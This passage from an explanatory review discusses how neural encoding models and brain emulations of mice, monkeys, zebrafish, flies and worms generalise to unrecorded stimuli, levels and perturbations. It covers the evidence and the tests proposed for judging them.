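A model with 1 million parameters trained on all the recordings did better with video than a model five times its size trained on only eight sessions. Increasing model size beyond 80 million parameters barely improved performance. Language models have improved a great deal by growing larger, but they have far more data to learn from.

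In these comparisons, *OmniMouse* was tested only on familiar types of stimulus and familiar animals. The training data already included moving stripes, noise and dots, and the seven test mice were among the 73 in training. More recordings of the same kinds of scene might raise the ordinary score without narrowing the gaps. Willeke and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety in their videos is already limiting the benefit of larger models, and call for more varied stimuli as well as larger recordings.

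Trying to cover everything by showing animals more and more images isn't realistic. Some image classifiers have learned from a billion images. In the monkey experiments, each photograph and the pause after it took 166 to 233 milliseconds, so showing an animal a billion images once would take five to seven years without a break. Choosing images that fill known gaps would be a better use of the time.

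### New levels of Super Mario Bros.

Encoding models can also fail on new material that looks much like their training data. For *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame*, Paugam, Pinsard and colleagues (2026) scanned five people for about 15 hours each while they played Super Mario Bros. They fitted encoding models to 20 levels and kept two others for testing. The same characters and scenery largely recur from level to level.

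The features came from four small networks with nearly the same design. One had learned to play the game by trial and error, another to copy the player's button presses, and a third to reproduce the features of a large image classifier. The fourth kept its random starting weights. The researchers also tested the classifier.

On new playthroughs of the familiar levels, the game-playing network did best, but the differences in R² were less than one percentage point. The random network came close to the trained ones. On the two new levels, R² dropped substantially for every model and was often negative for the network that reproduced the classifier's features.

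R² is a stricter measure than correlation. If a model's predictions are all too high by exactly one standard deviation of the measured brain activity, but otherwise perfect, the correlation is 1 and R² is 0. A negative R² on a new level may partly reflect a wrong baseline, which would be easier to correct than a wrong pattern.

Accuracy also varied widely among the 20 familiar levels. Prediction scores for the game-playing and button-copying networks were strongly correlated across levels (0.88 to 0.99), even though the two networks played poorly on different levels. Brain activity was evidently easier to predict on some levels than on others, whichever network supplied the features. An average over familiar levels does not show this variation, and someone who tested a model only on a level where brain activity is easy to predict would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

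The reason the models failed on the new levels is less clear. Reviewers of *Training neural networks from scratch in a videogame* doubted that training the networks from scratch caused the failure, because the random network failed too. One suggested that the ridge regression had overfitted. Another argued that the two held-out levels must be unusual, since the random network had never trained on any level and all of them should have been equally new to it. But the regression weights were fitted on the 20 familiar levels, so they could favour those levels regardless of the network's training. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had only two new levels, and the results for those two differed considerably.

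*Brittle Brain Encoding* (Harel, 2025) makes it harder to treat a good score on familiar data as evidence of brain-like processing. The study used the raw contents of the game console's memory as features for predicting players' brain activity. On familiar levels, these features worked about as well as those from a game-playing network or a random network, but none of the three generalised to new levels. A console's memory is organised nothing like a visual cortex, but during a familiar level it changes in step with what the player sees and does, so a regression can use it to predict brain activity.

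Pretraining on varied photographs may help, but the evidence is mixed. In Paugam (2024), an image classifier generalised to new levels better than two networks trained on the game. In the 2026 study, the classifier did worse on new levels than the game-playing network and even the random one.

### Distance from the training images as a warning

Madan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict the loss of accuracy before recording any new responses. They passed all the images through a pretrained classifier, ResNet-18, and measured the cosine distance between feature vectors u and v:

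D(u, v) = 1 − u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖).

The distance D(u, v) is 0 when the vectors u and v point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The score for the whole test set is the average distance from each test image to its closest training image. This is nearly the same as the nearest-neighbour score used to detect unfamiliar inputs. When both vectors have length one, ‖u − v‖² = 2D(u, v), so D and Euclidean distance pick the same nearest neighbour.

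To test the measure, they picked a random photograph in each session and ranked the others by their distance from it. They trained on images from the nearest 80%, skipped the next 10% to leave a gap, and tested on the two remaining groups of 5%. Accuracy was lower on the nearer group than on familiar images, and lower still on the farther group. Across these tests, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy was −0.49. These tests are a little circular, since the same features defined the groups and measured the distance. The splits by colour and contrast are a fairer test, and they gave a correlation of −0.45. Maximum mean discrepancy and a classifier trained to tell training images from test images both tracked accuracy less closely.

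A correlation of −0.45 is useful but not strong. If distance and accuracy were jointly Gaussian, the more distant of two randomly chosen test sets would have the lower accuracy about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The shorter paper reported −0.76, from fewer sessions. Both figures combine sessions from different monkeys and electrodes, and accuracy varies between these for reasons other than distance, so the measure might predict accuracy better within one animal.

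A researcher planning a simulated experiment could calculate the distance for the intended images with almost no effort, then record real responses to some of the most distant ones before trusting the simulated responses to the rest. The distance is more useful for choosing which responses to record than for flagging images beyond a fixed threshold, because a rank correlation does not show how much accuracy drops at a given distance.

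The measure can raise false alarms and miss real failures. Stripes and noise patterns are probably far from any natural scene in a classifier's features, yet the mouse model predicted responses to them well. A distance alarm would have discouraged researchers from running the experiments in which the model succeeded. New levels of Super Mario Bros. share most of their scenery with the old ones, so they might be close in those features even though accuracy collapsed.

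The usefulness of these distances depends largely on whether the classifier's features represent what the neurons respond to. A classifier learns to recognise a mug in bright or dim light, so it may give bright and dim photographs of the mug similar features, while a neuron that is sensitive to brightness may respond to them very differently. The features can also be unreliable for images unlike anything the classifier trained on, which Madan and colleagues left for future work. Averaging the distances can hide a single very unusual image.

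Like any check on inputs alone, the distance can't detect changes in the animal, such as drowsiness or a moved electrode. The same limitation applies when researchers use whole-brain models to predict the effect of silencing neurons, because silencing changes the brain, not what the animal sees.

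## Brain emulations and the situations nobody recorded

An encoding model can predict how neurons respond to an image without working the way the brain does. A brain emulation is an attempt to copy the workings too. *State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) calls a model a simulation if it reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation if it does so through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was gone.

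Researchers build whole-brain models in two main ways. One is to record many neurons and fit a network that predicts their activity, without knowing how the neurons connect. The other is to trace the wiring of a preserved brain under a microscope to produce a map called a connectome, give each neuron a simple rule for when it fires, and run the model. Some models start from a connectome and fit whatever it lacks, such as the strength of each connection. A network fitted only to recordings may be very accurate and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

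### How far the models have got

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with neuron counts that the Allen Institute published in May 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Largest recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, in several individuals | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain, roughly once a second |
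| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | About 1 million neurons |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Tiny regions, in patients |

Even the worm has not been fully emulated. The BAAIWorm model covers 136 of its neurons in fine detail and makes a simulated body zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Another group fitted general-purpose networks to recordings from 284 worms and could forecast activity for roughly 15 to 20 seconds. They estimated that forecasting about two minutes would need recordings from some 8,400 worms.

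The Allen Institute describes a model of 230,000 neurons in one column of the mouse visual cortex. It estimates that full emulations of the fly and zebrafish brains will take three to eight years, and a human one a few decades.

### Why recordings leave the circuit undetermined

More recordings of the same kind may not reveal how a circuit works. Suppose neuron C receives input from neurons A and B, and its response is

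c = w_A·a + w_B·b,

where a and b are the activity of A and B, and the weights w_A and w_B are the strengths of their connections. In every recording, A and B fire together, so a = b and

c = (w_A + w_B)·a.

If C's response always equals A's activity, the recordings show that the weights add up to 1 but not how they divide. Three of the possible models are:

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Response when both fire | Response when B is silent |
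|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three fit every recording perfectly, but when B is silent their predictions range from a full response to none. If connections can also be inhibitory, the range has no limit. For example, weights of 3 and −2 fit the recordings equally well and predict three times the full response.

Checking whether trained networks disagree might not reveal the problem. With ridge regression's penalty on large weights, every run would produce weights of 0.5 and 0.5, because an even split has the smallest sum of squares. A monitor that checked the inputs could flag A firing alone as unfamiliar, but it could not determine which prediction was right.

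Real neurons seldom fire in perfect step, so long recordings do contain some information about the split. But if the activity of A and B has equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, estimating the difference between the weights as precisely as their sum takes

(1 + 0.99)/(1 − 0.99) = 199

times as much data. Neurons that nobody recorded cause a further problem. If a hidden neuron drives both A and C, A will seem to drive C even with no connection between them, much as unseen meals made insulin seem to raise glucose.

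An experimenter can settle the question by silencing B while A fires. C's response then equals w_A, and subtracting it from 1 gives w_B. Optogenetics, which uses light to activate or silence genetically altered neurons, makes such experiments possible in living animals. A connectome also helps, since B's weight must be zero if B has no route to C. If both neurons connect to C, however, the experimenter still needs another source of data to determine their weights.

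In the largest experiment of this kind that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently than the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Perturbation has its own limits. Targeting single neurons reliably is still difficult in zebrafish, and the light used to stimulate neurons can interfere with the light used to record them. A perturbation also tests the circuit only in the animal's current state. If C fires only when its total input passes a threshold, silencing B in a quiet animal may have no effect on C, even if B strongly affects C when the animal is fleeing.

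### Stimulating a model of the zebrafish brain

Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, fitted a network to recordings of larval zebrafish. One part of the network combines information across neurons and from the stimulus at each time step, and another combines each neuron's own recent history. The network uses about four seconds of activity to predict the probability that each neuron will fire at the next step. A second network converts brain activity into behaviour.

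On a fish left out of training, the mean error in those probabilities was below 0.02. When the model ran on its own predictions, its errors grew more slowly than the number of steps. The behaviour network's predictions had an average correlation of 0.42 with the fish's behaviour, which corresponds to about 18% of the variation in that behaviour.

The error of 0.02 is hard to judge by itself. If the average firing probability were 0.02, a model that always predicted zero would have the same error, and the article doesn't report that baseline. Testing on a new fish is a real distribution shift, and the model handled it, but the test included only one such fish.

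Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues then fed random patterns of neural activity into the model. These produced only a small subset of behaviours, mostly ones already common in the data. When they instead searched for patterns that would produce chosen behaviours, the model produced a much wider range, including new ones. They conclude that realistic behaviour requires highly structured neural activity.

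That may be true of fish, but the experiment took place entirely inside the model. The design of the behaviour network, which processes each neuron separately and then averages over all of them, could also explain the result. If the random inputs are independent, an average over 100,000 neurons varies only 1/316 as much as the value for one neuron. The later layers would then receive nearly the same input for almost every random pattern, and the predicted behaviour would hardly change, regardless of how a real fish would respond.

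The patterns that produced new behaviours are no more reliable as a guide to the real fish, because they lie outside the training data and the search selects them for their effect on this particular network. Stimulating a real fish with some of them would test the predictions. Until someone does, the results describe how the model responds to unfamiliar brain states, which is useful for choosing experiments but is not evidence about the fish.

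### A fly rebuilt from its wiring

The fruit fly offers a better test of the second approach. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned one fly's connectome into a network of 172,433 neurons without fitting anything to data. A spike changes the input to the next neuron by

s × n × 0.275 mV,

where n is the number of synapses between the two and s is +1 or −1, depending on whether the first neuron's predicted transmitter excites or inhibits.

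The researchers first stimulated 15 pathways whose role in real flies was already known. Seven carried the signal, met the criterion for the animal's behaviour, and stopped working when the connections were shuffled. The pathway in which sugar activates a feeding neuron is weaker evidence than the other six, because the figure of 0.275 comes from an earlier model whose builders chose it to produce that effect.

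Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body in arenas with odour sources behind walls. The simulated flies reached 95% of the sources, compared with 18% with shuffled wiring and 7% for a random walk. However, the wiring contributed less to this result than it might appear, because a hand-written rule calculated each turn from the difference in odour between left and right. The network supplied only the strength of the fly's attraction to the odour. In a smaller arena, flies without a mushroom body, the brain's centre for learning about odours, reached none of three sources. When the researchers set the attraction to a constant, the same flies reached all three.

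The network also navigated well despite unrealistic neural activity. An odour activates 5% to 10% of a real fly's Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body, but in the model it activated 68% of them, and most kept firing without any odour. This did not visibly affect behaviour until the simulated flies had to learn. After the researchers paired an odour with a punishment signal, none of 20 flies approached it, as expected. But punishment alone had the same effect, so the flies had not learned to associate the two. Reducing the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of the original corrected this.

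Escape failed for another reason: the giant fibre, the cell that triggers a fast take-off, responded to neurons that detect an approaching object but did not activate the motor neuron it drives in a real fly. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, normally help carry this signal. The connectome omits them and includes only the 13 chemical synapses between the two cells, which make up 0.5% of the motor neuron's input. The pathway worked once the researchers added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

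### What a convincing test would look like

Lifelike movement is poor evidence that a brain emulation is accurate if the software between brain and body has learned to produce that movement. In March 2026, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* described a connectome-based fly that walks to food, grooms itself and eats. The company acknowledges that its staff chose the links between brain and body partly by hand, that the walking controllers had learned to imitate real flies, and that the body could not yet perform an escape. Two weeks later, The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported that a network based on a worm's connectome could also move a fly's body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's own connectome into a controller, but that controller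 would have to be compared with ones wired differently before good walking counted as evidence for the connectome.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose combining several kinds of test. The first checks whether the model can predict neural activity that was not used to fit it. The ZAPBench benchmark, for example, provides ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and scores a forecast of the next 30 seconds. A reasonable standard is that the model's errors should be no larger than the differences between repeated trials in the same brain. The second test compares a simulated animal's behaviour with a real one's in new environments, but no developed benchmark exists for this. The third compares the effects of activating or silencing the same neurons in the model and the animal.

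In the two-input circuit, all three models would pass the first test if A and B fired together in the held-out recordings. They would also pass the second if neither input fired without the other in the new environments. To tell the models apart, the developer would have to silence one of the inputs and keep the results out of the fitting.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing human emulations at two levels. Network-level tests would compare firing rates, the intervals between spikes, synchrony, and responses to stimuli. Person-level tests would include standard tests of memory, planning, language and motor skill, along with questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the original person rather than score well, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have trouble reading. Linssen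 and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

A single pass mark would hide which unfamiliar situations a model can handle. *Evaluating Foundation Models for the Brain*, a proposal from 2025, would grade models by the kind of shift they survive:

- Surface shifts are changes in recording hardware or noise.
- Functional shifts are changes in the brain's state or the task.
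- Structural shifts are changes of individual or species.

By this scheme, the zebrafish model passed a small structural test, but stimulating it at random was not a functional test, because there was no real response to compare with. The fly model's failure to escape would count as a functional failure. Silencing a neuron does not clearly belong to any of the three groups, so a grading scheme for emulations would probably need to add perturbation.

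### Would a model built from mechanisms extrapolate better?

Linssen and Koene expect detailed mechanistic models to generalise better than statistical ones, and compare the mechanistic models to weather forecasts based on air currents rather than the previous days' temperatures. A situation that is new for the whole brain may be a new combination of events that are ordinary for its parts. If the model has the right rule for each neuron, it can predict the result without data from that situation. In the two-input circuit, a model with the correct weights would predict the effect of silencing B even if nobody had recorded it.

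An earlier model of the fly's brain, also built from wiring, provides some support. It predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and according to Minnick and colleagues, experiments confirmed most of the predictions. The zebrafish and visual cortex models have not yet made successful predictions about perturbations like these. But The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* notes that most published connectome models have made predictions about simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings. Success on those functions is weaker evidence about functions that nobody has recorded.

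The main argument against this optimism is that the biology missing from a model may matter only in rare states. The simulated fly found nearly every odour source without gap junctions, and no number of extra odour tests would have revealed that it could not take off to escape a predator. Most models also leave out hormones and other chemicals that change how neurons respond during hunger, stress or sleep, so they could closely match a calm, fed animal but be wrong about a starving one. Individual differences add to the uncertainty, because as many as 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

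A fitted network can capture the effects of a mechanism that a mechanistic model leaves out, as long as its training data cover the relevant state. Recordings of a hungry animal, for example, include the effects of its hormones, even if nobody knows what those hormones do. A mechanistic model can simulate unrecorded states, provided its builders included the right parts. Fitting a connectome-based model to perturbations made in many states would combine these strengths, but it would still depend on researchers knowing which states to include.

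Nobody has tested an emulation as a replacement for any function of a human brain. The human-scale model that ran on 14,000 graphics processors showed that computers can run a simplified network of that size, but it did not show that such a network could replace living tissue. The evidence on how emulations behave in unfamiliar conditions comes from work on small animals, much of it using simulated bodies.
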